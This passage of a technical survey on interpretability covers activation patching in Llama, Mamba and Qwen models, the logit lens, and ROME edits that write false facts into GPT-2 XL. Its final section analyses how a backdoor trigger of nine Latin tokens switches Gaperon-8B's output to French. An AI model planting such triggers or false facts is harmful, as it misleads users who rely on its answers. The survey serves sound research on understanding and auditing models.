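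This differs from the three-step account, in which the relation determines which fact the heads extract. In the additive account, the relation also contributes candidate answers, and some subject heads are only weakly affected by it. An experiment by Variengien and Winsor on the same model suggests that the final token's state does more than direct attention. They tried to make the model name a story's character on prompts that ask for its season. Patching the final token's state gave the character's name an average probability of 0.69. When they left the state unchanged and forced all heads to attend to the story as they would for a question about the character, the probability was only 0.14. The rest of the effect seems to come from late MLPs, which respond to the question that the state contains.

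The same study found that the heads involved vary considerably between prompts. Two prompts share only 18% of their most important components on average, while repeated measurements on the same prompt share at least 73%. One head in layer 20 contributes when the answer is "Valencia" but has almost no effect for other cities. An edit to a single head can therefore work on one prompt and fail on a nearly identical one, even though the whole state at that layer has the same role in both.

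### Questions with several answers

When a prompt asks for three cities in a country, the model has to keep track of which ones it has already named. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) studied such lists in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, using prompts that asked for cities of a country, songs by an artist or films with an actor. They kept only the cases where all three answers were correct, which left more than 100 for each model on each topic.

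Converting the output of each attention step and MLP at the final token into logits shows which tokens it raises or lowers. In the middle layers, attention mainly raises the subject's name. From the middle layers onward, MLPs raise all three answers, including those the model has already given. From about layer 28, attention begins to lower the earlier answers and the MLPs strengthen the effect, so the model recalls the answers before it removes repetitions.

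The earlier answers also help with recall. Yan and Jia added noise to them and then restored the output of attention at the final token. This recovered the correct next answer most strongly in the middle layers and the last few layers. The final token seems to read the earlier answers twice, once to find more items of the same kind and once to rule out repeats.

The MLPs have a larger role in these two newer models than in the three-step account. Attention usually brings the answer itself to the final token in GPT-2, but in the newer models it mostly brings the subject, which the MLPs at that position then turn into answers. The list of cities is a partial exception, because attention also raises the answers around layer 25. Fierro and colleagues likewise found that MLPs do much of the extraction in multilingual models, although attention still dominates for English prompts. The subject may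 therefore reach the final token several layers before the answer appears there.

### A model without standard attention

Mamba is a family of language models that replaces attention with a running memory, which each layer updates token by token. One token's influence on a later one through this memory can still be written as an entry in a table, like an attention weight. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) set these entries to zero across a window of nine layers and compared the results with those from GPT-2 on 672 facts that all the models knew.

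Hiding the subject from the final token did the most damage in layers somewhat past the middle in both GPT-2 and Mamba. GPT-2 depended on the relation most in the very early layers, while the Mamba models depended on it only in the later ones. Llama 3 and Mistral gave results like those of other transformers, so the difference probably comes from the architecture.

The late arrival of the subject is thus the more general finding, and reading the relation early is one of several ways a model can recall a fact. In the first version of Mamba, stopping the last token from drawing on itself in the final nine layers raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, even for facts to which the model had given a low probability. Nobody has explained this effect, so it is still hard to interpret a change in probability after a knockout in these models as a simple measure of lost information.

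### Choosing the depth by the part of the answer

If a transformer's final token collects the task before the subject or text, the depth of a patch at that token determines which part of the answer changes. A patch made before the task arrives has no effect, because later layers still collect the task from the base prompt. A patch made after the task arrives, but before the subject or text, changes only the task. A deeper patch changes the whole answer. No patch depth changes only the subject or text, because the state already contains the task by the time they arrive.

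Patching the final token's state at a middle layer can counteract distracting text in a prompt. Variengien and Winsor inserted text into stories so that the model would ignore the question about the city and name a different one. On Pythia-12b, a Russian sentence naming a false city, repeated seven times, reduced accuracy from 100% to 15.5%. They then took the final token's state from a single prompt that they knew to be clean and patched it into every run at the best middle layer, which raised accuracy to 97.5%. A patch at a much deeper layer would have copied the clean prompt's city into every answer. On stories without a distraction, the patch lowered accuracy by two percentage points. The test covered only one type of question, and the patch protects only the question, so it would not have repaired a change in how the model reads the story.

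These intermediate answers also affect which metric to use for a sweep over layers. In the translation experiment, a patch at layer 14 changes the output from the Chinese word for "lemon" to "limone". A flip rate that counts only changes to the source prompt's answer, "libro", would record a failure, and the logit difference between the Chinese word and "libro" leaves out the word the model prints. To see the change, the experimenter has to include the mixed answers among the candidates, as Dumas and colleagues did.

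The apparent crossover layer also depends on how the two prompts differ. In Llama 2 7B, control would seem to pass to the final token around layer 12 if the prompts differed only in output language, and at about layer 16 if they differed only in the word to translate. In Yan's arithmetic experiments both prompts are additions, so the crossover near layer 16 of Llama 3 8B shows the depth at which the final token has the necessary information from the numbers. It doesn't show when the model identified the task as addition.

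## At which layer does the final token take control of the answer?

The final token takes control of the answer from the rest of the prompt at the crossover layer, the first layer after which overwriting the final token's state flips more answers than overwriting the states of all the other tokens.

In three studies of arithmetic in 8-billion-parameter Llama models, the final token takes control of the answer slightly past the middle of the network. A fourth study, on instructions, measures something slightly different, and one of its results is hard to reconcile with the architecture.

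### Three-digit addition

Yan used the base version of Llama-3-8B, which has 32 blocks, and prompts such as "Calculate: 210+213 = ". The two numbers were random, between 1 and 999, with a sum between 200 and 999. The model's tokenizer has a single token for every whole number up to 1,000, so the next token is the complete answer. The model answers correctly about 99% of the time.

The table gives the share of runs in which the model printed the source prompt's sum after each edit. Layer 0 is the embedding.

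| States overwritten | After layers 0–16 | After layers 17–32 |
|---|---|---|
| Final token only | 0% | 100% |
| All other tokens | about 99% | about 0% |

The crossover layer is therefore 17. The final token's state is useless for the transfer before block 17 and sufficient after it, so the attention step in that block must bring in essential information about the numbers.

Yan also tested whether the model needs attention after this point. The experiment zeroed the attention output at every position, from a chosen starting block through the last, and left the MLPs running. In the results table, accuracy falls to about 0% if the removal starts at block 17 and stays at 99.9% or more if it starts at block 18. Yan contradicts the table in the text, writing that removal from block 17 onward is harmless. The patching results support the table, because without attention in block 17, the final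 token would never receive what it lacked after block 16.

When a patch at the final token succeeds, later blocks may still be reading information from other tokens that both prompts share, such as the plus sign. The second experiment shows that the last 15 blocks don't need this information. With attention switched off in those blocks, they cannot read from other tokens, but their MLPs still turn the final token's state into the correct sum.

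### Changing 423 to 453

Past the crossover, it is also possible to make a smaller edit to the final token's state instead of replacing it entirely. Yan gives the example of a prompt whose sum is 423 and an edit meant to change the tens digit from 2 to 5.

1. Collect the final token's states, at one layer past the crossover, from many prompts whose sums have the hundreds digit 4.
2. Average the states for sums with the tens digit 5, subtract the average for sums with other tens digits, and scale the result to length one. Call this direction $u_5$. Compute $u_2$ in the same way for the tens digit 2.
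3. Run the prompt whose sum is 423, and after the chosen block change the final token's state to
$$h_N^l - \beta u_2 + \alpha u_5.$$
4. Let the remaining blocks run. The new digit is worth $(5-2) \times 10 = 30$ more than the old one, so the model should print 453.

The edit counts as a success only if the model prints exactly that number. Yan chose the strengths $\alpha$ and $\beta$ using a small set of edits and kept them fixed for the full test.

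Such edits work if the directions come from sums with the same hundreds digit as the sum being edited. Directions learned from sums in the 700s, for example, mostly fail on sums in the 400s, even at the right layer and token. Yan repaired most of these failures by rotating the directions with a matrix fitted to the data, but a random rotation didn't help.

The mismatch grows with depth. In a related test on the ones digits, the cosine similarity between matching directions from different contexts fell from 0.94 at layer 17 to 0.41 at layer 28. (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.) Directions learned from one wording of the prompt worked about as well for two other wordings, but much worse for a third. A fixed vector therefore has to suit the context as well as the layer and token position, while a whole-state patch carries the context along with the digit.

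### How long can the tokens wait?

In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) removed as much communication between tokens in the same model as they could without spoiling its answers. Their main task was A+B+C, with each number between 0 and 100, and they used two methods.

Context-aware mean ablation makes every token wait. It replaces the state at position $i$ after $w$ layers with an average over other prompts of the same form that have the same token at that position:

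$$\tilde h_i^{w} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,h_i^{w}(x') \;\big|\; x'_i = x_i\,\big]$$

In "42 + 20 + 15", the edit replaces the state at "20" with the average state at "20" over prompts of the form "A + 20 + C", where A and C are random. This average still reflects the number 20, its position and the fact that the prompt adds three numbers, but it doesn't depend on 42. The final token is the same in every prompt, so the average there contains no information about any of the three numbers.

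Attention-based peeking works like attention knockout, except that the researcher lists the tokens each position may attend to and blocks the rest. The marker at the start of the prompt always stays on the list because the model fails without it.

Mamidanna and colleagues first increased the number of waiting layers. Performance held up with 15 and collapsed with 16. (One sentence in the paper gives 14 waiting layers, but layers 0 to 14 make 15.) They then stopped all tokens except the final one from attending to other tokens in any later layer, which did not reduce performance. Finally, they reduced the number of layers in which the final token could attend to the others. Two layers were enough, and in the last 15 layers the final token could attend only to itself and the start marker.

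Faithfulness, the share of correct answers among the prompts that the full model gets right, was 0.995 for A+B+C. Llama-3-8B can therefore add three numbers without first computing A+B at an earlier token. All the computation that depends on the specific numbers can take place at the final token, after a short burst of attention.

The early layers still matter. Replacing the average with the bare embedding, or running each number through the waiting layers on its own, reduced faithfulness to zero. Both replacements probably give the later layers states unlike any they normally receive, so the drop doesn't show exactly what the early layers contribute.

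### Where the reduced model fails

The same reduced model does poorly on some other calculations. The table compares a few of them with the accuracy of the full model.

| Calculation | Model | Accuracy of the full model | Faithfulness of the reduced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+B+C | Llama-3-8B | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| A−B−C | Llama-3-8B | 0.748 | 0.995 |
| A−B+C | Llama-3-8B | 0.296 | 0.312 |
| A−B+C | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.977 | 0.967 |
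| A×B | Llama-3-8B | 0.937 | 0.710 |
| A×B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.737 | 0.503 |

Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that Llama-3-8B has no consistent method for A−B+C, since it rarely gets the answer right even with all its connections intact. The result for Llama-3.1-8B, which is good at this calculation, fits that explanation. Multiplication doesn't fit as well, because Llama-3-8B gets 94% of the products right but the reduced model gets only 71% of those right. Multiplication may need more exchange between the tokens, or a longer period of transfer, than addition.

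Faithfulness also depends on how the question is worded. It was 1.000 on "The sum of A and B is" but 0.02 or less on a word problem about cookies and on a short Python program, although the full model answered more than 99% of these prompts correctly. The tokens of a word problem evidently have to exchange information before layer 15. The final token could still take control at the usual depth, because the low faithfulness shows only that the averaged states of the other tokens lack something it needs.

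The transition is less abrupt in two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Their best reduced models for two-number calculations had nine waiting layers, followed by seven and eight layers of transfer, but kept only 44–79% of the correct answers. Mamidanna and colleagues note that their methods need a tokenizer with one token per number. Qwen and Gemma models split numbers into digits, so the experiments would have to be adapted to find where those models make this transition.

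A reduced model can also work in a way that the full model does not. To check for this, the researchers cut the final token's attention to the other tokens in the full Llama-3-8B, one layer at a time. Cutting it in layer 15 seriously hurt performance on every calculation, and cutting it in layer 16 did so on all but two. Layer 13 also mattered for A−B+C and A−B−C, even though the reduced model solves A−B−C almost perfectly without it. So the full model seems to use at least one route that it could do without.

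### Do the two addition studies agree?

Mamidanna and colleagues count layers from 0, so their layers 15 and 16 are the 16th and 17th blocks. Yan's main text counts blocks from 1, which puts the crossover in the 17th block. Both studies therefore find that the final token has everything it needs once the 17th block has run. (Yan's appendix runs the blocks up to number 31, as if counting from 0. On that reading the crossover is in the 18th block, and the studies differ by one.)

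Mamidanna and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with Yan's on the 16th block. Mamidanna and colleagues removed attention heads from the two transfer layers one by one, and accuracy on A+B+C was still 95.5% after they removed 59 of the 64. Two of the remaining heads, both in the 16th block, attend to the second and third numbers, and one in the 17th block attends to the first. If the 16th block already copies a number to the final token, overwriting the other tokens afterward should leave that number in place and produce a sum that mixes numbers from both prompts. But Yan reports that this edit transfers the source prompt's exact sum about 99% of the time.

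The 17th block might read all the numbers again and override the earlier copy. Or the 16th block might bring in something common to every addition prompt in Yan's set, and cutting it off might break the calculation for that reason. Yan's prompts also have two larger numbers instead of three small ones. A sweep that patches one number at a time would distinguish these explanations.

### Weekday questions have more than one crossover

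As in the translation experiments, the crossover layer depends on how the two prompts differ. *Arithmetic in the Wild* shows this in Llama-3.1-8B with questions such as "What day is three days after Friday?" The researchers patched whole states between 4,096 pairs of questions that the model answers correctly. They count layers from 0.

Suppose the base prompt is the question about Friday, with the answer "Monday", and the source prompt is the question of which day is two days after Monday, with the answer "Wednesday". Overwriting the final token's state after layer 15 makes the model combine the source prompt's "two" with the base prompt's "Friday" and answer "Sunday". Such patches gave the expected mixed answer 81% of the time. From about layer 18 onward, the same edit gives "Wednesday". Overwriting the weekday's token stops working after layers 15–17, which suggests the weekday reaches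 the final token in layer 18.

The crossover would therefore lie near layer 15 if the two prompts differed only in the number of days, and near layer 18 if they differed only in the weekday. The model treats months and hours similarly.

Like the subject of a factual question, the weekday arrives too late for a whole-state patch to change it alone. The researchers therefore also replaced only part of the state. They trained a matrix $R$ whose $k$ columns are perpendicular directions of length one, and copied the source state along those directions only:

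$$h \leftarrow h + R\,(R^\top h_{\text{source}} - R^\top h)$$

This edit, applied between the attention step and the MLP of layer 18, changed only the weekday in 98.7% of test cases using eight directions, and only the number of days in 98.5% using a separate set of eight. Right after the MLP, the edit could no longer cleanly change either part, but a third set of directions transferred the finished answer in 98.3% of cases. Because the method searches for directions that produce the desired output, success at one place is weaker evidence than the difference between the results before and after the MLP. That difference suggests that this MLP combines the weekday and the number of days into the answer.

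### When does a model stop needing the instruction?

Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, tested three instruction-tuned Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, on prompts that contain all the facts needed for the answer. In one of the three tasks, the base prompt lists "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange", names "glyph" as the field to return, and ends with a request for a one-word answer. The source prompt is identical except that it names "fruit". In the other two tasks, the model has to say who wanted to go to a given place, or give the first or last letter of a word.

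Overwriting the keyword's states often flips the answer in the early layers but almost never does in later ones. To locate the change, Pola and Balasubramanian fitted each flip-rate curve with two flat lines separated by a single break. They call the layer just before the break the onset of the instruction. Its depth varies with the task and the model, but it isn't systematically deeper when the prompt requires two steps, such as finding a field and then giving the first letter of its value. Because the fitted curve always has one sharp break, it can't show whether the real change is sudden or gradual.

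The onset also isn't quite the crossover layer. Yan overwrote all the tokens before the final one, while Pola and Balasubramanian overwrote only the keyword. Once attention has copied the keyword's information to the words that follow it, overwriting the keyword has little effect, even if the final token hasn't received any of that information yet. In the 8-billion-parameter model, patches at the final token begin to work somewhat after the onset. The words of the closing request may hold the information between those layers. Overwriting the keyword and the closing request together could test this.

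As a control in the same study, Pola and Balasubramanian also overwrote tokens in the list of facts and found a flip rate of zero at every layer. This result is less informative than it seems, because the facts come before the keyword. Their states are therefore identical in both runs, and the edit changes nothing.

### Why the lower peak at the final token is puzzling

Pola and Balasubramanian report that the flip rate peaks lower at the final token than at the keyword. They interpret this to mean that the final token influences the answer less. That conflicts with the fact that overwriting the final token's state after the last block must reproduce the source run's prediction.

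Suppose the model answers 90% of the source prompts correctly. Overwriting the final token's state after the last block then gives the source answer in exactly those cases. Overwriting the keyword's embedding before the first block has the same result, because the prompts differ only in the keyword. The keyword curve at the embedding therefore has the same value as the final-token curve at the last block's output. If the sweep includes that output, the final-token curve should reach at least 90%.

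The paper doesn't explain the gap, so the following explanations are inferences.

The patched token may not be the one that predicts the answer. Software for instruction-tuned models usually adds markers after the user's text. If the patch was at the last word of the request instead of the last marker, the guarantee wouldn't apply, and the flip rate should fall again in the last layers. However, Pola and Balasubramanian define the position as the last token before the model's first output token, which counts against this explanation.

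The sweep may also have ended before the output of the last block. This would remove the strict contradiction, but in the arithmetic studies the final token has full control long before that point. Some answers may instead consist of several tokens, in which case a patch could change the first token while the rest of the word still follows the base prompt. The researchers describe their answers as single tokens, so this would affect only words they had misclassified.

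The model's mistakes on the source prompts cannot explain the final token's lower peak, because they lower both curves by the same amount. Until someone repeats the sweep and records the exact position and layer, that lower peak is poor evidence that the final token has less control than the keyword.

### Reading an answer before the last layer

The logit lens is a quick way to guess what a model is about to predict. It applies the model's output step (Norm, $W_U$ and the softmax) to a state from the middle of the network, much as Geva and colleagues did to read "Marvel" and "Stark" from the state of "Iron Man". It requires only one run of the model on a single prompt. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it on the AI Alignment Forum in 2020.

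Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, applied the lens to a text about the Fourier transform in Gemma-2-2B. At the position of "chord", which is followed by "into" in the text, the lens gives "chord" or "chords" up to layer 10, "itself" at layers 11–17, and "into" from layer 18 on. At other positions, it gives meaningless fragments of program code in the middle layers. Across 1,000 Wikipedia passages, the lens output switched from the current token to the next one around layer 17 of 26, although individual tokens switched at different depths.

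In arithmetic, the crossover layer and the layer at which the answer becomes readable are several blocks apart. Mamidanna and colleagues found that the correct sum appears among the lens's top three tokens only from around layer 24, in both the full model and the reduced one. The table lists this result with the others, counting all blocks from 1. The results come from two closely related Llama models and several kinds of prompts, so the depths are only roughly comparable.

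| Event at the final token | Block | Study |
|---|---|---|
| A whole-state patch transfers the sum | 17 | Yan |
| The last number arrives | 17 | Mamidanna and colleagues |
| An MLP combines the numbers | 19 | *Arithmetic in the Wild* |
| The logit lens shows the sum | about 25 | Mamidanna and colleagues |

A patch lets the blocks after the chosen layer run, while the lens skips them. If the final token's state contains 210 and 213 but not yet their sum, a patch will still make the model print 423, because later blocks do the addition. The lens won't show 423, because the state doesn't contain it yet. Yan calls the crossover the "result-writing boundary", but at that depth the model may have only the information it needs to compute the result.

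There is good evidence that the addition happens later. *Arithmetic in the Wild* identifies 28 neurons in the 19th block's MLP that take part in the addition. Setting just these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

Even a finished result can be in a form that the lens can't decode. For "six months after August", the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 to "February" in later layers. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the state from before this conversion into an ordinary addition prompt, the model printed the expected number, or that number plus 100, in more than 60% of cases. It never printed a month. Someone who searched the earlier state for "February" would conclude that the model hadn't worked out the answer, even though that state already determines it.

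The state may also represent the answer along directions that the output matrix doesn't read. A trained lens corrects for this by fitting a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$ for each layer and applying the output step to $(I + A_l)h^l + b_l$. Lombardo and colleagues compared the trained lens with the logit lens on eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. After the first layer, the trained lens already ranked the model's eventual prediction first at roughly 20–30% of positions. The logit lens did so at about 1% of positions in the early layers, 3–10% in the middle layers and 30–50% in the last layers.

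Some of the trained lens's early success could come from the current word alone. After "of", "the" is a good guess whatever the rest of the sentence contains. Lombardo and colleagues note that their evidence is correlational, and they did not test whether the model uses the information the lens finds.

### Readable states that don't control the answer

An answer can be readable from a state that has no effect on the output. In the simplest case, an earlier token's state contains the whole answer after the last attention step, when information can no longer move from that token to the final one.

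*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this pattern in vision transformers that count objects. These models split an image into pieces, treat each piece as a token, and predict the count from an extra token called CLS. In the last layers, a linear classifier could recover the count from the tokens that show the objects, but patching those tokens hardly affected the prediction. Patching them in the middle layers did change the prediction, even though the classifier recovered the count poorly there.

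The CLS token also contained a fairly accurate count at a layer where patching it changed nothing. According to the study, this was because attention was still adding information from the other tokens. The answer can therefore be readable at the deciding position before the crossover as well as after it.

In a Gemma language model, *Representation Without Control* (2026) found a direction at layer 18 that indicates whether a gain or loss described in the prompt has been realised. Pushing the state along this direction did not reliably change how much risk the model took in its bets. This is weaker evidence than a failed whole-state patch, because the model might use the same information along a different direction.

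Outside arithmetic, too, an edit can control the answer at a layer where the answer is not yet readable. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies *function vectors*, which make a model perform a task such as naming a country's capital. In an instruction-tuned Llama model, adding such a vector worked best at layer 5 on average, but the logit lens could not read the capital until layer 30. The vector seems to encode the task, and the model needs the layers in between to carry it out.

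In all these patching experiments, "control" means control of the next token, which need not be the model's eventual answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examined models that write out their reasoning before answering. Swapping whole states at layer 20 of Qwen3.5-4B often changed which candidate answer the model mentioned next, but the answer at the end of the reasoning changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. The paper reports this result as exploratory. A separate steering test failed its own check, because pushing the model toward a different answer at the point where it states its answer changed none of 400 items. Without an edit known to work, a null result at another position can mean either that the position has no control or that the edit was ineffective.

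A lens can still give a useful first estimate of the crossover. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) used a trained lens on multiple-choice questions and on classifying reviews as positive or negative, and recorded the first layer at which the top-ranked tokens were all permitted answers, such as A, B, C and D. In GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 2 7B, this layer matched the transition found by patching. In Llama 3 8B, the patching transition came earlier than the lens indicated, so an experimenter who relied on the lens would have started editing the final token too late in the network. The top-ranked tokens in that model included "neutral" for the reviews, although it wasn't one of the options, and sometimes one of the answer letters in lower case.

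## When is an earlier token the better place to edit?

Before the crossover layer, the information that determines the answer is still at earlier tokens, so only an edit there can change the answer. Editing an earlier token also lets every later token attend to the edited state, whereas a late-layer edit at the final token changes little beyond the next word.

### Two places where one state brings a fact back

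The contrast between the two positions goes back to causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used in GPT-2 XL. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching in which the base and source runs use the same prompt, but the base run has noise added to the subject's embeddings. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the noise usually stops the model from answering "Seattle". The researchers then measure how much of that answer's probability returns when they restore each state from the source run.

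The two effective places were the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 15 of 48, and the final token in the late layers. Meng and colleagues found that restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token raised the answer's probability by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. At the final token, attention mattered more than the MLPs.

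They also restored a state at the subject's last token while keeping the later MLP outputs there at their noisy values. This removed the effect of restoring states from the lowest layers but mostly preserved it for states from higher layers. The result fits the account by Geva and colleagues, in which MLPs add facts to the subject's state.

### Changing the subject or changing the answer

If a prompt is about the Space Needle, we can overwrite the state at "Needle" with the matching state from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. When we do this in an early enough layer, later tokens receive information about the Eiffel Tower, whether the prompt asks for the city, the height or the architect. Overwriting the final token's state in a late layer can also change the answer from "Seattle" to "Paris", but the states at the subject's tokens still represent the Space Needle, so the model may return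 to Seattle in the next sentence.

Meng and colleagues' second experiment supports this distinction, although it edits the model's weights instead of a state. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a memory that returns a value vector for each key vector. The key $k$ is the vector inside the MLP at a chosen token, averaged over texts that end with the subject's name. An optimisation finds a value $v$ that makes the model give the new answer. ROME then changes the matrix to

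$$\hat W = W + \frac{v - Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}\,(C^{-1}k)^\top,$$

where $C$ describes how keys vary in ordinary text and helps to keep the outputs for other keys close to what they were. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$.

The researchers repeated the edit at many combinations of layer and token. It worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, and it generalized best to reworded prompts at layer 18. Edits that used keys from earlier or later tokens failed on reworded prompts or affected other subjects. Editing the attention weights in late layers made the model merely repeat the new answer.

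In the main test on GPT-2 XL, with 7,500 false facts, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 100% of the original prompts and 96.4% of the rewordings. On prompts about similar subjects, the correct answer remained more probable than the false one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. After an edit that made medicine Pierre Curie's field, the model wrote that he often collaborated with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister. The model had used the edited fact about Curie in a sentence that was not a direct statement of his profession.

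### Does tracing find the best layer for an edit?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, raised an objection to using causal tracing to choose a layer for weight edits. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and traced the effect of MLP outputs, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time. Separately, they used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, trying nine different layers. They measured success with a rewrite score:

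$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the false answer, so a score of 1 means that the edit achieved the largest possible increase.

The strength of a fact's tracing effect at a layer barely predicted how well an edit there worked. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits at a layer should work best for facts with strong tracing effects there. At layer 6, the default for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

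ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation between layers must come from the last layer, which leaves little for tracing to explain. A plausible reason for the failure there is that ROME writes the new fact at the subject's last token, and after the last attention step that information can't reach any other token.

However, the objection also has support beyond ROME. Hase and colleagues tested three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The link was strongest when the task most resembled tracing, in that the model had to produce the right answer despite noise in the subject's embeddings. Even then, ignoring the tracing result and editing an early-to-middle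 layer worked better.

The two findings can both be true because Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts, while Hase and colleagues compared individual facts. An average trace can show which range of layers is generally good without predicting the best layer for one fact. Hase and colleagues' objection concerns the layer more than the token, since they accept that tracing revealed the role of the subject's last token and that ROME works better there on average than at other tokens.

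It also applies less directly to overwriting a state, because tracing itself overwrites states. Replacing a state with one from another subject is close to the original experiment. Changing a weight or adding a steering vector is a different intervention, so the best layer for it has to be tested separately.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers can store a fact, though only some happen to do so. Information builds up over many layers, so a strong edit at one of them may override what the others contribute. But they note that swapping a transformer's layers usually does great damage, which suggests that the depth at which information enters the residual stream should matter.

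### Locking a state and isolating layers

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* examines how the subject's state comes to support an answer. It uses 2,000 prompts for each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). One prompt is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German". The experiments edit all the tokens of the name together, using two operations.

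The first operation, "lock", freezes the name's states after layer $l$. Every later layer receives the same states at those positions:

$$h_e^{l+k} \leftarrow h_e^{l} \quad \text{for all } k > 0$$

The other tokens continue as usual and can still attend to the name. If the model still answers "German", the name needed no more processing after layer $l$. The earliest such layer averaged 4.61 in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, but was as late as 15 or 20 for some facts.

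The second operation, "isolate", tests which of the layers before that point are necessary. It sends the name's embedding straight into the first chosen layer, and each chosen layer's output straight into the next chosen one. In the skipped layers, the name's positions hold states from a prompt about another person, such as Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English", so those layers can supply only misleading information about the subject.

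A search makes each jump as long as possible. In the Merkel example, jumping from the embedding to layer 5 produces "English", so the search jumps to layer 4 instead, which still gives "German". From there it can jump to layer 8. The resulting path of layers is sufficient for the answer, and each layer in it is necessary.

These paths averaged 5.91 steps in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, counting the embedding. About a third of the Llama paths and 78.6% of the Qwen paths skipped at least one layer. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* concludes that no single layer retrieves the fact.

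When the search could also use deeper layers, it found a different working path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. On average, these paths ended at layer 13.93 in Llama and 18.06 in Qwen. The search shows only that a path can work when an experimenter forces the model to use it, so these paths may be a form of self-repair, or the models may never use them in an ordinary run.

### Why the finished state can still be insufficient

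The name's state after layer 5 or 8 does not always contain everything the model needs, although locking might seem to show that it does. A further experiment supplied the finished state to all later layers but put another person's states in the earlier ones. Llama then failed to give the right answer for 44.5% of the facts, and Qwen for 56.05%.

The two experiments differ in what information other tokens can copy before the state is finished. With locking, the name's early states are genuine and the following words can copy information from them, whereas in the second experiment those words have already copied information about someone else. For 50.1% of the main paths in Llama and 63.8% in Qwen, a later token needed genuine information from at least one layer along the path. In about 15% of all paths, this was true as early as layer 0.

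An edit to the name can therefore come too late even if the final token hasn't yet read it, because the tokens in between keep the information about Merkel they have already copied. Starting the replacement at an earlier layer prevents some of this copying. If the name has several tokens, the edit should cover them all or come after the last one has collected the relevant information from the others.

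The name still matters after its state is finished. In both models, replacing its states from that point on with those of another person eliminated the correct answer in more than 99% of cases. So there is usually a range of layers in which the subject's state contains the fact and later tokens still depend on it.

The study suggests a possible explanation for Hase and colleagues' finding that a layer with a weak tracing effect can still be a good place for a weight edit. If a fact takes several steps to compute, an edit can succeed by changing any necessary step, including one that doesn't store the fact. The study didn't edit any weights, so this explanation remains untested. The alternative paths also complicate it, because a step isn't strictly necessary if the model can bypass it.

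### Is the subject's last token equally important in every model?

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts and focusing on the subject's last token. In the GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP outputs there had strong effects, as Meng and colleagues had found. In the Qwen models, restoring early attention outputs mattered more. The DeepSeek model in the main comparison showed the same pattern as the Qwen models, but it is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further, so it isn't independent evidence about another architecture.

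A second test gave a different result. Choe and colleagues restored a state, then cut off one component's contribution by putting its noisy output back. In the Qwen models, doing this to early attention hardly reduced the effect. They argue that the method didn't suppress attention enough. In a third test, they set the outputs of attention or the MLPs to zero over five consecutive layers and counted how many of the tokens favoured by the subject's state were related to the subject. Attention again contributed more than the MLPs in the Qwen models. This test measures what the subject's state contains, not whether the model would still have given the right answer.

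The disagreement matters little for an edit to the whole state, because the state includes both components' outputs. It matters more when replacing only one component's output, because a component that works well in Llama may be a poor choice in Qwen, even at the same token. In Qwen, early attention may be collecting information from the rest of the name. If so, an edit to the last token alone would have to come after this step to change the whole subject.

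### A trigger that the final token reads early

The subject of a factual question can remain a useful place to edit through many layers of the network. Kulumba and colleagues studied a trigger in Gaperon-8B, a sequence of nine Latin tokens that switches the output to French, and found that it loses its importance at a much earlier layer. The nine tokens form three words of three tokens each, and the ninth is also the final token of the prompt.

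Many attention heads in layers 3–7 together move information about the trigger to the final token. The strongest head contributes only about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together contribute 20–25%. Kulumba and colleagues found that five of the six possible orders of the trigger's three words produced French at least 96% of the time, while the fully reversed order produced it 69.8% of the time. When they shuffled the nine tokens across word boundaries, only 12% of prompts favoured French. The model apparently detects each word from the order of its tokens, then combines the three words in a way that depends little on their order.

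The researchers directly tested edits to the first eight trigger tokens only from layer 28 on. In those tests, replacing all eight with noise had almost no effect, but replacing the ninth as well removed the switch.

Another experiment blocked attention to the trigger's tokens. Blocking it only in late layers made no difference, but extending the blocking to earlier layers, down to layer 17, gradually weakened the switch. The final token may therefore attend to the trigger again around layer 17, even though its own state is enough to restore the switch from about layer 7 on.

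The method could also exaggerate the evidence for this second reading. It set the trigger's keys and values to zero. A zero key gives an attention score of 0, so the trigger still receives some attention weight, whereas attention knockout would give it none. Some of the loss in the trigger experiment could therefore come from attention going to zero vectors.

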